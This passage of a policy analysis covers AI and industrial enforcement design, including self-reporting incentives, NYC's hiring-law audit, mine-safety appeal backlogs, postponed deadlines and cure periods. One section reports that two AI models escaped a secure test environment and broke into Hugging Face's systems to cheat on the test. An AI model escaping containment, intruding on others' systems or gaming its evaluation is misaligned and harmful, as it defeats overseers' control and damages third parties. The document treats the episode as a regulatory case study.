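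The main measure was the number of toxic releases from abnormal events such as ruptured tanks. Regular audits should prevent some of these by catching worn equipment or lapsed training. After disclosing, facilities had 20 percent fewer such releases than the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year. They had averaged 1.7 a year beforehand.

Regulators also inspected these facilities 17 percent less often, although the EPA had never promised fewer inspections. In interviews, inspectors disagreed about how to treat a disclosure. One said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another thought a company with one known mistake was probably making others.

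The results depended on the facility's record. Among facilities with no recent violations, those that disclosed had 23 percent fewer releases and 23 percent fewer inspections than those that did not. Among facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action, those that disclosed had only 7 percent fewer releases, which could easily be due to chance, and no detectable reduction in inspections. The difference between the two reductions in releases was only weakly significant (p = 0.06), so the results do not rule out that self-reporting can help companies with bad records.

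In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that the facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that the reduction in scrutiny therefore seems justified. But companies chose whether to disclose. A new manager who cares about safety might start reporting violations and replace old tanks in the same year, so releases would have fallen even without the policy. Matching facilities on their past records cannot rule this out. Facilities also report their own releases, though one that had just begun to audit itself would probably record more of them.

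*Should you turn yourself in?* (Stafford, 2007) reports a different pattern for hazardous waste. Facilities that disclosed violations faced fewer inspections afterwards, but those with poor records benefited more. This may be because facilities with good records already had few inspections, or because different officials enforce the two sets of rules. Stafford also found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. This fits the theory, since a company that expects an inspector soon has more to lose by staying silent.

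Both the Audit Policy and the Texas AI law give companies 60 days to correct a violation. The Audit Policy gives a company this time only if it finds the violation before the regulator does, so the company has a reason to look. The company may also have to pay whatever it saved by not complying, and it can't use the policy repeatedly for similar violations. In Texas, a company that never looked for violations gets as much time as one that did. But the Audit Policy does nothing about companies that neither look for violations nor expect an inspection, so the regulator has to find their violations itself.

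### New York City's hiring law

New York City provides the clearest evidence of this problem in AI regulation. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such a tool must obtain an independent bias audit, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied largely on complaints to find violations.

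In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors checked 32 companies and identified 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

These were potential violations, and the sample was small, but the gap suggests that the department often failed to recognise violations even when it looked. If it recognised one violation in 17 and reviewed every employer once a year, a violator would wait 17 years on average for a notice. If it reviewed only a tenth of employers each year, the average wait would be 170 years. Hiring more staff to do the same kind of review would therefore achieve little.

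The department had particular difficulty with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. As a result, applicants often did not know that an algorithm had screened them. Applicants who do not know this have no reason to complain, so a system that depends on complaints will miss the employers that hide the most. Employers also have a reason to publish nothing, because publishing a flawed audit makes them easier to catch.

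The lack of a published audit also doesn't prove a violation, because the employer may not use a tool that the law covers. The department could better identify covered employers by asking the companies that sell hiring software for lists of their customers in the city, or by requiring employers that use no such tool to say so publicly. A false statement would then be a separate violation and easier to prove.

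The department also handled the complaints it did receive poorly. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent intake of complaints, incomplete records, limited enforcement on the department's own initiative and inadequate reviews of bias audits. Inadequate reviews also affect corrections, because an official who cannot judge the quality of a bias audit cannot tell whether an employer has fixed a bad one. In *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DLA Piper notes that the Comptroller called current enforcement "ineffective" and expects the criticism to press the department to do more. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

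### How the EU learns of breaches

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers than New York's department but also has few people to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began in August. They have to evaluate highly complex models that companies update often. The office can't test every new version thoroughly, so it needs others to tell it which ones to examine.

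In *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened for reporting suspected breaches. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach of the rules that only the office enforces. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report a provider that fails to meet its duties on matters such as documentation, copyright and cybersecurity. People who work with model providers can report violations confidentially through a separate whistleblower tool. Mätzler adds that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

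The channels are likely to reveal different things. A member of the public can see that a chatbot does not identify itself as AI, but not that its developer skipped a safety test. A company that builds on a model will notice missing documentation, though it may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. Only insiders are likely to know that a developer ignored a worrying test result. The office therefore relies heavily on a few employees to report the most serious risks, and they may endanger their careers by doing so.

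By March 2026, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. In the other member states, a person with a complaint about an AI system might not have known where to send it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 showed how much regulators depend on companies for information. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

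Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office could not yet enforce the rules for model providers in July, so it could do little to force an earlier answer. Its new powers will help it investigate incidents, but only after it learns of them.

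This incident would have been hard to keep secret because Hugging Face, a victim outside the company, had its own reasons to find out who had entered its systems. If a model escaped from a test and damaged nothing beyond its developer's computers, perhaps only a few employees would know. Detection would be much less likely, so the developer would have much less incentive to report the escape.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). It is too early to know whether OpenAI's openness about the incident will count in its favour. If other developers conclude that it did not, they will have less reason to disclose incidents they could hide. Under the formula, if a company faces the full penalty even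 after reporting, it gains from reporting only when detection is certain.

Laws that make reporting compulsory, such as California's SB 53, try to solve this by fining developers that don't report. Suppose a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework leads to an incident, and both that failure and the failure to report carry a $1 million fine. The developer pays $1 million if it reports and $2 million if it stays silent and the state finds out, so a developer that cares only about fines reports if it expects at least a 50 percent chance of detection. At a 10 percent chance, the fine for silence would have to be $9 million for reporting to be worthwhile.

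People may report more readily than this calculation implies. In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) ran an experiment in which participants did a production task and could report their own accidents. Dishonesty was common, but participants reported more accidents when reporting was mandatory than when it was voluntary. Friesen and Gangadharan attribute this to a dislike of lying, since hiding an accident is a lie only if there is a duty to report it. In a company, however, lawyers and managers may decide together what to disclose, and the engineer who saw the incident may have no say.

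## Delay through appeals, thresholds and postponed deadlines

Firms can also gain time by contesting penalties, by improving just enough to avoid the next sanction, or by persuading lawmakers to postpone a rule. After the United States raised fines for unsafe mines, the share of violations that operators contested rose from 6 percent in 2005 to 27 percent in 2009, and contested violations could not count towards the heaviest sanction. Most mines warned of that sanction improved enough to avoid it, but about a fifth got worse again within roughly two years. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI by up to 16 months, and Colorado has postponed its AI law by 11 months. It is unclear whether these postponements led firms to slow their preparations.

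### What a delay is worth

A firm gains from a delay if it saves more than the delay costs:

V = S × T − L − D

V is the value of the delay, S the yearly saving from not complying, T the number of years gained, L the extra legal cost, and D any interest or daily penalties that build up during the delay.

Suppose a firm saves $200,000 a year by not complying, and an appeal that costs $80,000 postpones compliance by 20 months. The firm saves about $333,000, or $253,000 after the cost of the appeal, even if it loses and pays the original fine in full. Paying a $1 million fine 20 months late would save it another $133,000 at an interest rate of 8 percent, unless the regulator charges interest.

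A daily penalty that runs during the appeal can remove the gain from delay. In this example, $550 a day would cancel the yearly saving, and the Texas minimum of $2,000 a day would cost the firm about $1.2 million. But it also discourages firms with a good case from appealing, because they face a large bill if they lose. Charging interest and recovering what the firm saved by complying late would cancel the gain with less risk to honest firms.

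A firm that puts off a one-off cost, such as a $1 million testing system, for 16 months saves only the interest, or about $107,000 at 8 percent. If there is a 20 percent chance that lawmakers will drop the duty, waiting saves another $200,000 on average. Firms therefore have more reason to wait when a law looks likely to change.

### Contested citations in American mines

Explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors in 1976. The operator had repeatedly corrected violations and then let them recur. In 1977 Congress created a tougher sanction for mines with a "pattern of violations". Once a mine has this status, the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must order miners out of the area affected by each further serious violation until the operator fixes it.

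MSHA weakened the sanction in its 1990 rules by counting only final citations, which excluded any that an operator was still contesting, and by warning a mine before imposing it. The 1977 act required neither step. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010), some commenters predicted that operators would challenge every serious citation to postpone the sanction. MSHA replied that operators needed clear notice of which citations would count.

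Operators had little reason to contest fines while they were small. In 2006, three accidents killed 19 miners, and Congress and MSHA responded with more inspections and much higher penalties, including fines of up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation. The table uses figures that Joseph Main, then head of MSHA, gave at the House Committee on Education and Labor hearing *Reducing the Growing Backlog of Contested Mine Safety Cases* (2010).

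| Year | Violations cited | Penalties proposed | Share of violations contested | Newly contested citations | Contested citations that became final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 128,000 | $24.9 million | 6% | 7,200 | 7,182 |
| 2006 | 140,000 | $35.1 million | 7% | 10,036 | 6,071 |
| 2007 | 145,000 | $74.5 million | 15% | 19,546 | 7,574 |
| 2008 | 174,000 | $194.2 million | 24% | 46,792 | 13,456 |
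| 2009 | 175,000 | $141.2 million | 27% | 46,526 | 20,393 |

An independent commission with ten judges heard these disputes and could not keep up. Its backlog grew from 2,100 cases in 2006 to about 16,000 in early 2010, when each judge had an average of 746 cases. Contested cases that ended in 2009 had taken an average of 587 days from citation to decision, up from 374 days in 2006. Each new contest lengthened the queue, which made contesting more attractive to other operators.

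The backlog also protected mines from the pattern sanction. The committee's chairman, George Miller, cited an MSHA estimate that 48 mines, with more than 6,000 miners in total, would probably have faced tougher penalties without the backlog.

Operators still had to correct a hazard while they contested the citation, so a contest postponed the fine and the mark on the mine's record, but not the repair. Some repairs were still slow. A later audit by the inspector general, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins summarises, covered 706,007 citations and similar notices from 2013 to 2019. MSHA closed 31 percent of them after the deadline it had set for the correction. Some of these delays may have occurred because an inspector returned late to a hazard the operator had already fixed.

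### Which contests were justified?

Miller accused some operators of abusing the appeals process to avoid higher penalties. Glenn Thompson, the senior Republican at the hearing, blamed changes in government policy. Until February 2008, operators could usually meet MSHA officials to discuss a citation before the agency proposed a penalty. MSHA then suspended most of these meetings, and from 2009 an operator had to file a formal contest to get one.

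The timing gives some support to both explanations. The contested share doubled in 2007, when MSHA's higher penalties took effect but the meetings were still available. It rose again in 2008, and either change could have caused that increase.

Higher penalties also give operators more reason to pursue honest objections. Main's figures imply that the average contested violation in 2009 carried a proposed penalty of about $2,000, roughly five times the average for an uncontested one. An operator with no interest in delay might accept a mistaken penalty of $400 but contest one of $2,000.

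Few citations were baseless. MSHA or the commission withdrew about 0.5 percent of all citations in 2009. Even if operators had contested every withdrawn citation, these would have made up about 2 percent of contested citations.

However, most disputes were about how dangerous the violation was and how negligent the operator had been, not whether the violation had happened. These ratings affect the size of the fine, and only serious violations count towards a pattern of violations. MSHA had hired more than half of its coal inspectors since July 2006, and Main acknowledged that so much change could make enforcement inconsistent.

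The inspector general's audit suggests that some severity ratings were too high, so objections to them could be well founded even though hardly any citations were wrong about the violation itself. Between 2007 and 2009, MSHA's district managers recommended nine mines for the pattern sanction. Six avoided it because the Labor Department's lawyers or the commission had changed the citations against them.

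An operator that contests every citation is the clearest sign of strategic contests. Some operators contested up to 100 percent of their citations, and it is implausible that inspectors misjudged all of those violations. Ten corporations and the companies they controlled accounted for 39 percent of the contested violations in the backlog. MSHA could look for strategic contests more systematically by comparing mines close to the limit for a pattern of violations with mines far below it. If those near the limit contest more often and win less often, they are probably contesting to delay enforcement.

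### Upper Big Branch and the 2013 rule

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine had qualified in 2007 for a warning about a pattern of violations, but it avoided the sanction by reducing its serious violations. According to Insurance Journal (2010), Mine Safety and Health Administration officials conceded that the mine would have had a pattern of violations if they had counted all its contested citations. Inspectors had proposed more than $1 million in fines over the previous year, and the operator had paid 16 percent of that amount.

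MSHA had also failed to send the mine a second warning in late 2009 because a computer program left out eight citations. Main said the error did not contribute to the explosion, because the mine had cut its violations by nearly 65 percent without the warning.

That improvement may not have been real. In an internal review, MSHA (2012) found that the operator warned foremen when inspectors arrived, so they could correct violations before the inspectors saw them. The operator also recorded hazards in production reports instead of the official safety records, and intimidated miners into silence. An earlier sanction might have saved lives, but it would have relied on the same inspectors to find violations that the operator was hiding.

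Congress provided an emergency $23 million to reduce the backlog. Claims Journal (2011) reports that the commission still had 17,100 cases at the end of July 2011, only about 500 fewer than a year before, because operators had filed more than 11,000 new ones. Speeding up the courts reduced the backlog only slowly while operators still gained by contesting.

MSHA removed part of that gain in *Pattern of Violations* (2013), a rule that counts citations as soon as inspectors issue them. By then, the average contested case took 601 days to decide, up from 214 days in 2005. The rule also ended the preliminary warning. Operators can instead check every month on MSHA's website whether their mine meets the criteria.

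Industry groups challenged the rule in court. According to the law firm Dinsmore (2017), they argued that MSHA could now impose the sanction based on unproven allegations, whereas the old warning had let operators point out mistakes before a wrongful closure. The six mines that escaped in 2007–09 show that this risk is real. MSHA answers that a mine can seek an urgent review after the first order to withdraw miners, and that the constitution allows a hearing to follow the sanction when public safety is at stake. The commission screens such requests within 72 hours, so an operator should lose much less time to a mistake than the regulator used to lose to a contest.

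### What the new rule changed

No mine had been under an effective pattern-of-violations sanction before 2011. By August 2015, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had issued seven notices, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Recent Pattern of Violations reforms by MSHA led to significant improvements*. Mines that received a notice, or a warning under the old rule, later had 64 percent fewer serious violations and half the rate of injuries that kept miners off work. The number of mines that met the same screening criteria fell from 51 in 2010 to 12 in 2014, according to another Department of Labor release.

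These figures probably overstate the effect of the 2013 rule. They start in 2010, so they include almost three years under the old rule, when MSHA was already enforcing more strictly after the explosion. MSHA also selected mines when their records were at their worst, and many would have improved somewhat anyway. The department did not compare them with similar mines that received no notice. The mines also reported their own injuries, and some hid them. An audit of Brody Mine No. 1 in West Virginia found eight unreported injuries that had led to 367 lost working days, according to ISHN, a safety magazine.

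Under the rule, contesting a citation no longer keeps a mine out of the pattern category, but it can still postpone the fine. The Brody mine received a pattern notice in October 2013, after 253 serious violations in 12 months. It contested every withdrawal order that followed, according to a decision of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (2014).

The sanction does not always bring a mine into compliance either. By January 2025, a Louisiana salt mine had received 96 withdrawal orders in the two years since its notice, and an alumina plant in the same state had received 106 in 18 months, according to *US Department of Labor releases 2nd Pattern of Violations screening in 2024*.

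It is also uncertain how much the fines improved safety. MPR News' *Mines no safer despite $1 billion in fines, federal audit says* (2019) describes an audit that found no correlation between the penalties mines paid over 18 years and their safety. But dangerous mines receive more fines, which could hide any benefit. An earlier NPR investigation found injury rates 50 percent higher at mines that persistently ignored their penalties than at mines that paid. This does not show that fines improve safety, because careless operators may be worse at both safety and paying bills.

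Long delays may now return. GAO's *Mine Safety* (2025), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the commission was taking longer to process cases and had no plan to replace retiring judges. In May 2026 the government dismissed a commissioner and dozens of staff. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that the commission was likely to lose its quorum in August.

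### Improving just enough

Under the old mining rule, a mine that received a warning could avoid the pattern sanction by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30 percent or by reaching the national average for similar mines. Suppose similar mines averaged 10 serious violations for a given amount of inspection, and the warned mine had 30. It could avoid the sanction by reducing its rate to 21, still more than twice the average.

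MSHA sent 68 warnings to 62 mines between June 2007 and September 2009. Of the mines that stayed open until the next evaluation, 94 percent cut their rate by at least 30 percent, and 77 percent reached the national average. This success rate impressed industry groups, which wanted MSHA to keep the warnings.

But 13 of the 62 mines (21 percent) worsened enough within about two years to qualify for another warning. In 2011 MSHA wrote to one such mine that the mine had met its target, avoided the sanction and then returned to its earlier pattern. The agency concluded that warnings had encouraged some operators to make short-term improvements instead of fixing the causes of their violations.

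The evidence does not suggest that most mines aimed for the minimum 30 percent reduction, because their reductions would then have clustered just above it. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, seven of the first eight mines warned cut their violation rates by an average of 50 percent during the 90-day review, and the eighth closed. Some of the later relapses may also have been due to chance, because a mine's violation rate varies even when its safety practices stay the same. MSHA did not report how often similar mines without a warning got worse.

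Operators could also gain time by submitting a written plan for improvement. An operator that did so had 90 days from submission until MSHA finished its inspection, while one that did not had 60 days from the warning. Because operators had up to 20 days to write the plan, submitting one could gain them as much as 50 days. Plans ranged from a one-page memo to more than 80 pages, and MSHA did not check whether operators carried them out.

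MSHA managers created another threshold when they capped the number of warnings per field office in two rounds, because they were worried about the work of monitoring each mine. As a result, ten coal mines that met the criteria received no warning. An operator cannot count on such a cap, but it weakens the threat in the districts with the most dangerous mines.

Vague criteria may not help. From 1990 to 2007, MSHA had no numerical limits and relied on the judgement of its district managers, who never placed a mine in the pattern category. A better approach is to keep clear limits but make it harder for a mine to leave the category. MSHA lifts a pattern notice only after 90 days without a withdrawal order, or after an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations. A regulator could also measure improvement over a year or two instead of at one inspection.

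Fixed limits seem to cause similar behaviour elsewhere, such as the temporary improvements that Zou found around American air monitors.

### Deadlines that regulators cannot enforce

A whole industry can sometimes gain time by not being ready for a deadline. In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by about 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 1976. Nobody had a proven way to do this in mass production. The EPA could in principle keep any car that failed the test off the market, but manufacturers knew that no government wanted to close the American car industry and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

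The EPA refused a one-year extension in 1972. After a federal court told it to reconsider, the agency granted the extension in 1973, with weaker interim standards. Further postponements followed. In August 1977, with manufacturers about to produce 1978 models that could not meet the standards, Congress moved the deadlines to 1980 and 1981 and permanently relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

The economist Dennis Yao analysed this in 1988 as a game between a regulator and an industry that knows more about its technical abilities than the regulator does. If manufacturers invest heavily and succeed, the regulator learns that the standard is achievable and enforces it. If they invest little and fail, the regulator cannot easily tell whether they did not try or the standard was impossible to meet, so it may relax the standard. Manufacturers may therefore hold back research even when they could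 develop the technology.

Suppose meeting a pollution standard on time would cost the car industry $2 billion. If the industry is not ready, the regulator can close it or postpone the deadline. Closure would cost the country $50 billion, and another year of pollution would cost $3 billion. The regulator will postpone, and the industry can predict this, so a large fine on paper does not change its decision. A smaller penalty, such as a charge of a few hundred dollars on each car that misses the standard, might work better because a government could actually collect it.

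The threat is also more credible against one firm than against all of them. If one manufacturer meets the standard, customers can buy its cars while the regulator acts against the others. By the end of 1972, Honda had an engine that met the original 1975 limits, but the company was far too small to supply the American market. In a 2005 history of the episode, David Gerard and Lester Lave stressed the EPA's credibility, competition between manufacturers and uncertainty about the technology.

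The deadlines had some effect. Most 1975 cars in the United States had catalytic converters, which sharply reduced their emissions, even though the standards were weaker than Congress had planned. A deadline that is likely to slip can still speed up investment if the regulator replaces it with a demanding interim standard instead of simply pausing it.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and gave firms until August 2026 to prepare for most of the rules on high-risk systems. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission replied that there would be no pause. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which became law in 2026. It postponed the rules by 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by a year for AI in regulated products.

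Firms had a reasonable complaint. The act sets broad duties, such as managing risk and using suitable data, and technical standards are meant to turn these into specific tests. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to finish the standards by April 2025 but did not. A firm that built its own risk management system might have had to rebuild it once they appeared. Many countries had also not set up authorities to supervise firms.

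Critics saw the delay as a concession to industry at the expense of people's rights. People who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for protection against faulty systems. The standards are also voluntary, and the act had specified since 2024 what firms would have to achieve. Even without standards, a firm could have begun to list its AI systems, assign responsibility for them and test its data.

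The Commission first proposed that the duties start a fixed time after it confirmed that standards were ready, with a final date in case they never were. This would have spared firms from complying without guidance. But companies provide many of the experts who write the standards, so they could have postponed their own duties by working slowly. The final law avoids this problem by setting fixed dates, though there is still a temptation to ask for another delay if the standards are late again.

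EU regulators are in a stronger position than the EPA was in the 1970s. Banning one piece of hiring software would not stop companies from recruiting, and most of the duties for high-risk systems involve testing and documentation rather than inventing new technology. So regulators could enforce the rules against a few unprepared firms without closing an industry. The threat of enforcement is weaker if nearly every provider is unprepared, because acting against all of them at once could disrupt hospitals, banks and employers.

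### Colorado's path to 2027

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in May 2024, to take effect on 1 February 2026. It would have required firms to run risk management programmes, assess the impact of their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Industry opposed it, and the governor had reservations. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed the date to 30 June 2026 but did not agree on changes to the law's substance.

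In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The following month the state replaced it with a new act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original act never took effect, so firms that had waited to prepare for it saved the money that others had spent on preparing on time.

Businesses have since asked for more time. The attorney general published draft rules for the new act on 6 October 2026, less than three months before it takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for the duties in the rules to begin at least 12 months after the final version, with a grace period, or failing that, to begin in stages. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other industry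 groups also objected to the short time.

Some of the draft rules would take substantial work to meet. Firms would have to name the specific sources of the personal data behind a decision, including data brokers. If another company holds relevant data, the firm would have 15 days to tell the person affected by the decision which company it is. A bank that buys data through several intermediaries may have to change its contracts and software, and it cannot know exactly how until the rules are final. This is a stronger reason to postpone those duties than to postpone simple ones, such as telling applicants that a company uses an automated system.

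The attorney general offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind future decisions and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. That uncertainty also makes the promise less likely to encourage delay because, as with a discretionary cure, a firm that does nothing cannot be sure of escaping a penalty.

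If a longer period is impossible, the Chamber wants the rules to include a right to notice and cure. The act already has a cure right, but firms can lose it for knowing or repeated violations. The Chamber wants those terms to cover only "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance". A firm that corrected each violation after a notice might then keep the right indefinitely, much as in Texas. The change would protect a firm that makes two unrelated mistakes, but the attorney general could instead do that by defining "repeated" as a second breach of the same duty within a few years.

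### Did firms slow their preparations?

There seems to be no direct evidence that either postponement made firms slow down. Businesses' requests for more time do not show how they used the time they received. A firm may ask for a delay because it has done nothing, or because it has worked hard and found the task larger than expected.

Firms have a reason to wait because delay saves them money. A company that expected to spend €300,000 a year on the EU's high-risk duties saves €400,000 over a 16-month delay and pays no legal fees or daily penalties. The saving could be larger where safety measures slow production. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) estimates that coal mines had 20 percent fewer injuries after a flagrant violation but became 6 percent less productive. At that rate, a mine that sells $50 million of coal a year would lose about $3 million a year, far more than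 the maximum fine of $220,000.

Firms that have already hired staff or signed contracts may keep preparing to comply even if a deadline is postponed, and some customers ask for evidence of testing regardless of what the law requires. The European Commission's voluntary AI Pact invites companies to meet the key obligations of the EU AI Act. Firms that join are probably better prepared than others, so their progress would be a poor guide to the rest.

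Researchers could study the effect of the delay by comparing duties whose dates moved with duties whose dates did not. The EU delayed its high-risk rules but kept August 2026 as the date from which companies must tell users that a chatbot is AI. If companies advertised fewer compliance jobs after November 2025 for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, but about as many for chatbots, the delay would be a likely cause. Surveying the same firms about their spending before and after the change would be more direct, although firms hoping for another extension have a reason to say they are not ready.

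## Which enforcement steps suit which AI obligations

A warning followed by a short cure period suits duties that firms can meet cheaply and regulators can check from outside, such as labelling a chatbot. It works poorly for late incident reports, prohibited uses and dangerous models, because the harm may be permanent and the firm may gain a great deal by waiting. Regulators need to be able to restrict a dangerous model before they settle the fine. These matches are mostly inferences from other fields, since regulators have hardly begun to enforce AI laws. Fines that worry an ordinary business may also mean little to the largest developers, such as Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

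### Four questions about each obligation

A cure period does nothing for people the breach has already harmed, so the regulator should consider whether that harm is reversible. A shop can add a missing chatbot label, and few customers will have lost much in the meantime. But if a faulty system refuses a family a flat in March, they may be living somewhere worse by the time the landlord offers an appeal in June.

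The regulator also has to be able to check the correction. Anyone can load a web page and see whether it has a label. But *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) gives human oversight and cybersecurity as examples of requirements that are hard to test. For duties like these, the regulator has to trust the firm or pay for an expert.

A cure period may outlast the product it applies to. Suppose a developer replaces its model every 75 days, and the regulator discovers on day 30 that nobody assessed the model's risks. A 60-day cure period runs until day 90, but the developer withdraws the model on day 75 and never does the assessment. If the next notice covers only the next model, the developer can do the same again. Notices should therefore also cover later versions. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would do this for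 emergency orders, which would normally also apply to any model made by modifying the original model's weights.

Lastly, the regulator should ask what the firm gains by waiting to comply. Leaving off a label saves almost nothing, while skipping weeks of safety tests could let a developer release a model before its competitors.

The table applies these questions to five groups of obligations. The answers are judgements about typical cases.

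| Obligation | Can the harm be undone? | Can the regulator verify the fix? | Could the cure time outlast the product? | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public notices and documentation | Usually | Yes for notices; documents need an expert reader | Rarely for notices, sometimes for a model's documents | Small |
| Deployers' notices and appeals for automated decisions | Partly | Notices easily, quality of appeals only from case files | Rarely | Moderate, mainly staff costs |
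| Safety frameworks and incident reports | A framework can be rewritten, but lost warning time is gone | Only with inside access | Often | Large |
| Release of a model with severe risks | Often not | Only by testing the model | Often | Very large |
| Prohibited uses | Often not | Partly, since a firm can switch the use back on | Sometimes | Can be the product's whole income |

### Matching the steps

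The first responses and next steps below are inferences from those answers. The last column rates the evidence behind them.

| Obligation | First response | Next step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notices and documentation | Specific notice with 30 days to correct | Fine, then daily penalties | Moderate for simple faults, from a randomised trial on websites; weak for documentation |
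| Deployers' notices and appeals | Notice with up to 60 days, including review of past decisions | Fine that grows with the number of people affected | Weak, from privacy cases without a comparison group |
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | Framework: order to correct within weeks, with an outside check. Missed report: a fine, lower if the firm comes forward | Fine linked to revenue, and more frequent audits | Weak, from theory and studies of self-reporting |
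| Release of a model with severe risks | Immediate restriction and a quick hearing | Suspension, and a fine that covers the time since release | Very weak, mainly reasoning, with some support from mining |
| Prohibited uses | Order to stop, and a fine without a guaranteed cure | Surrender of profits, daily penalties, ban | Moderate that fines deter in other fields; none yet from AI |

Starting with a notice is easiest to justify for public labels. Most of the German website owners in the trial by Maass and colleagues had not known about the fault on their site, and few of those who fixed it relapsed. Documentation needs more caution, because a developer that receives a notice could write up tests it never ran. The regulator can ask for dated records from the time of the tests as well as the finished document.

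For automated decisions, the regulator has to decide what counts as a cure. Suppose an employer's software rejects 200 applicants a month, and the employer offers no appeals until the regulator sends a notice after ten months. If the employer then offers appeals only to new applicants, 2,000 people still have no way to challenge their rejection. The regulator could require the employer to reopen those cases. Employers in Colorado should have the information to do so, because the state's General Assembly requires deployers to keep records of compliance for at least three years after each decision.

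The quality of appeals is harder to judge. A reviewer who upholds 99 percent of the software's decisions may be approving them without reading them, or the software may be right. Crenshaw raises a similar problem with Colorado's draft rules, which presume that software influenced a decision if the person in charge saw its output and reached the same result. He argues that this penalises accuracy. A regulator could instead test how often reviewers catch known mistakes in a sample of cases.

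A cure period makes little sense for incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A 60-day cure period would be 20 times as long as the 72-hour deadline. By the time a late report is filed, other developers have also lost days in which they might have protected themselves.

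Safety frameworks are different because a developer can improve a weak one before anything goes wrong. The same bill would require very large developers to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess them at least every six months. After each assessment, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any weaknesses. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate, and the government would receive the result within 30 days of the assessment.

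The bill's section on verification sets fines for developers that refuse access, miss these steps or mislead the government, but not for a developer whose plan the verifier finds inadequate. In that case, the government could order another assessment, and the public would see a redacted report. If the danger were imminent, the verifier would have to refer the case for an emergency order. A serious weakness that is not yet an emergency would therefore embarrass the developer but carry no obvious penalty, so the bill lacks a middle layer of the enforcement pyramid where one would be useful.

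For a model with severe risks, waiting for the developer to cure a violation could be disastrous. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, so an order has to come before the release. Texas could not issue such an order under its AI law, because the attorney general can sue only over a system that a firm has already deployed (Ferraro and Saber, 2025, *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*).

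The 60-day Texas cure period also covers prohibited uses. Suppose an app for making illegal images earns $50,000 a month, and the notice arrives after eight months. By the end of the cure period, the firm has earned $500,000. Even if a court then treats the violation as incurable and imposes a single maximum fine of $200,000, the firm keeps $300,000. However, the court might count several violations, and other laws may apply.

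Some bans are less clear than this one. A company may honestly disagree with a regulator about whether a sales chatbot is persuasive or illegally manipulative. The regulator could order the company to stop at once but waive the fine if the company's reading of the law was reasonable. Regulators have yet to show how they will handle such cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) found no announced enforcement actions under the AI Act as of early 2026, although authorities had been able to enforce its bans since August 2025.

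### Terms of a cure right

Allowing a firm only one cure for each provision would end the cycle of cures and relapses that Texas permits. But a hospital group with 40 AI tools might use up its only cure on an honest mistake in one of them. A legislature could restore the right to cure after three years without a violation. This would give a warned firm a reason to comply, as the return to lighter inspection does in Harrington's model. No study has tested such a limit directly.

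Discretion to refuse a cure seems more valuable for AI than for most privacy rules, because more of the possible harm is permanent. In the privacy example, a 40 percent chance of refusal was enough to make the firm comply. Colorado's attorney general could make refusals easier to predict by publishing a list of factors, as the ICO did, without promising any firm a cure.

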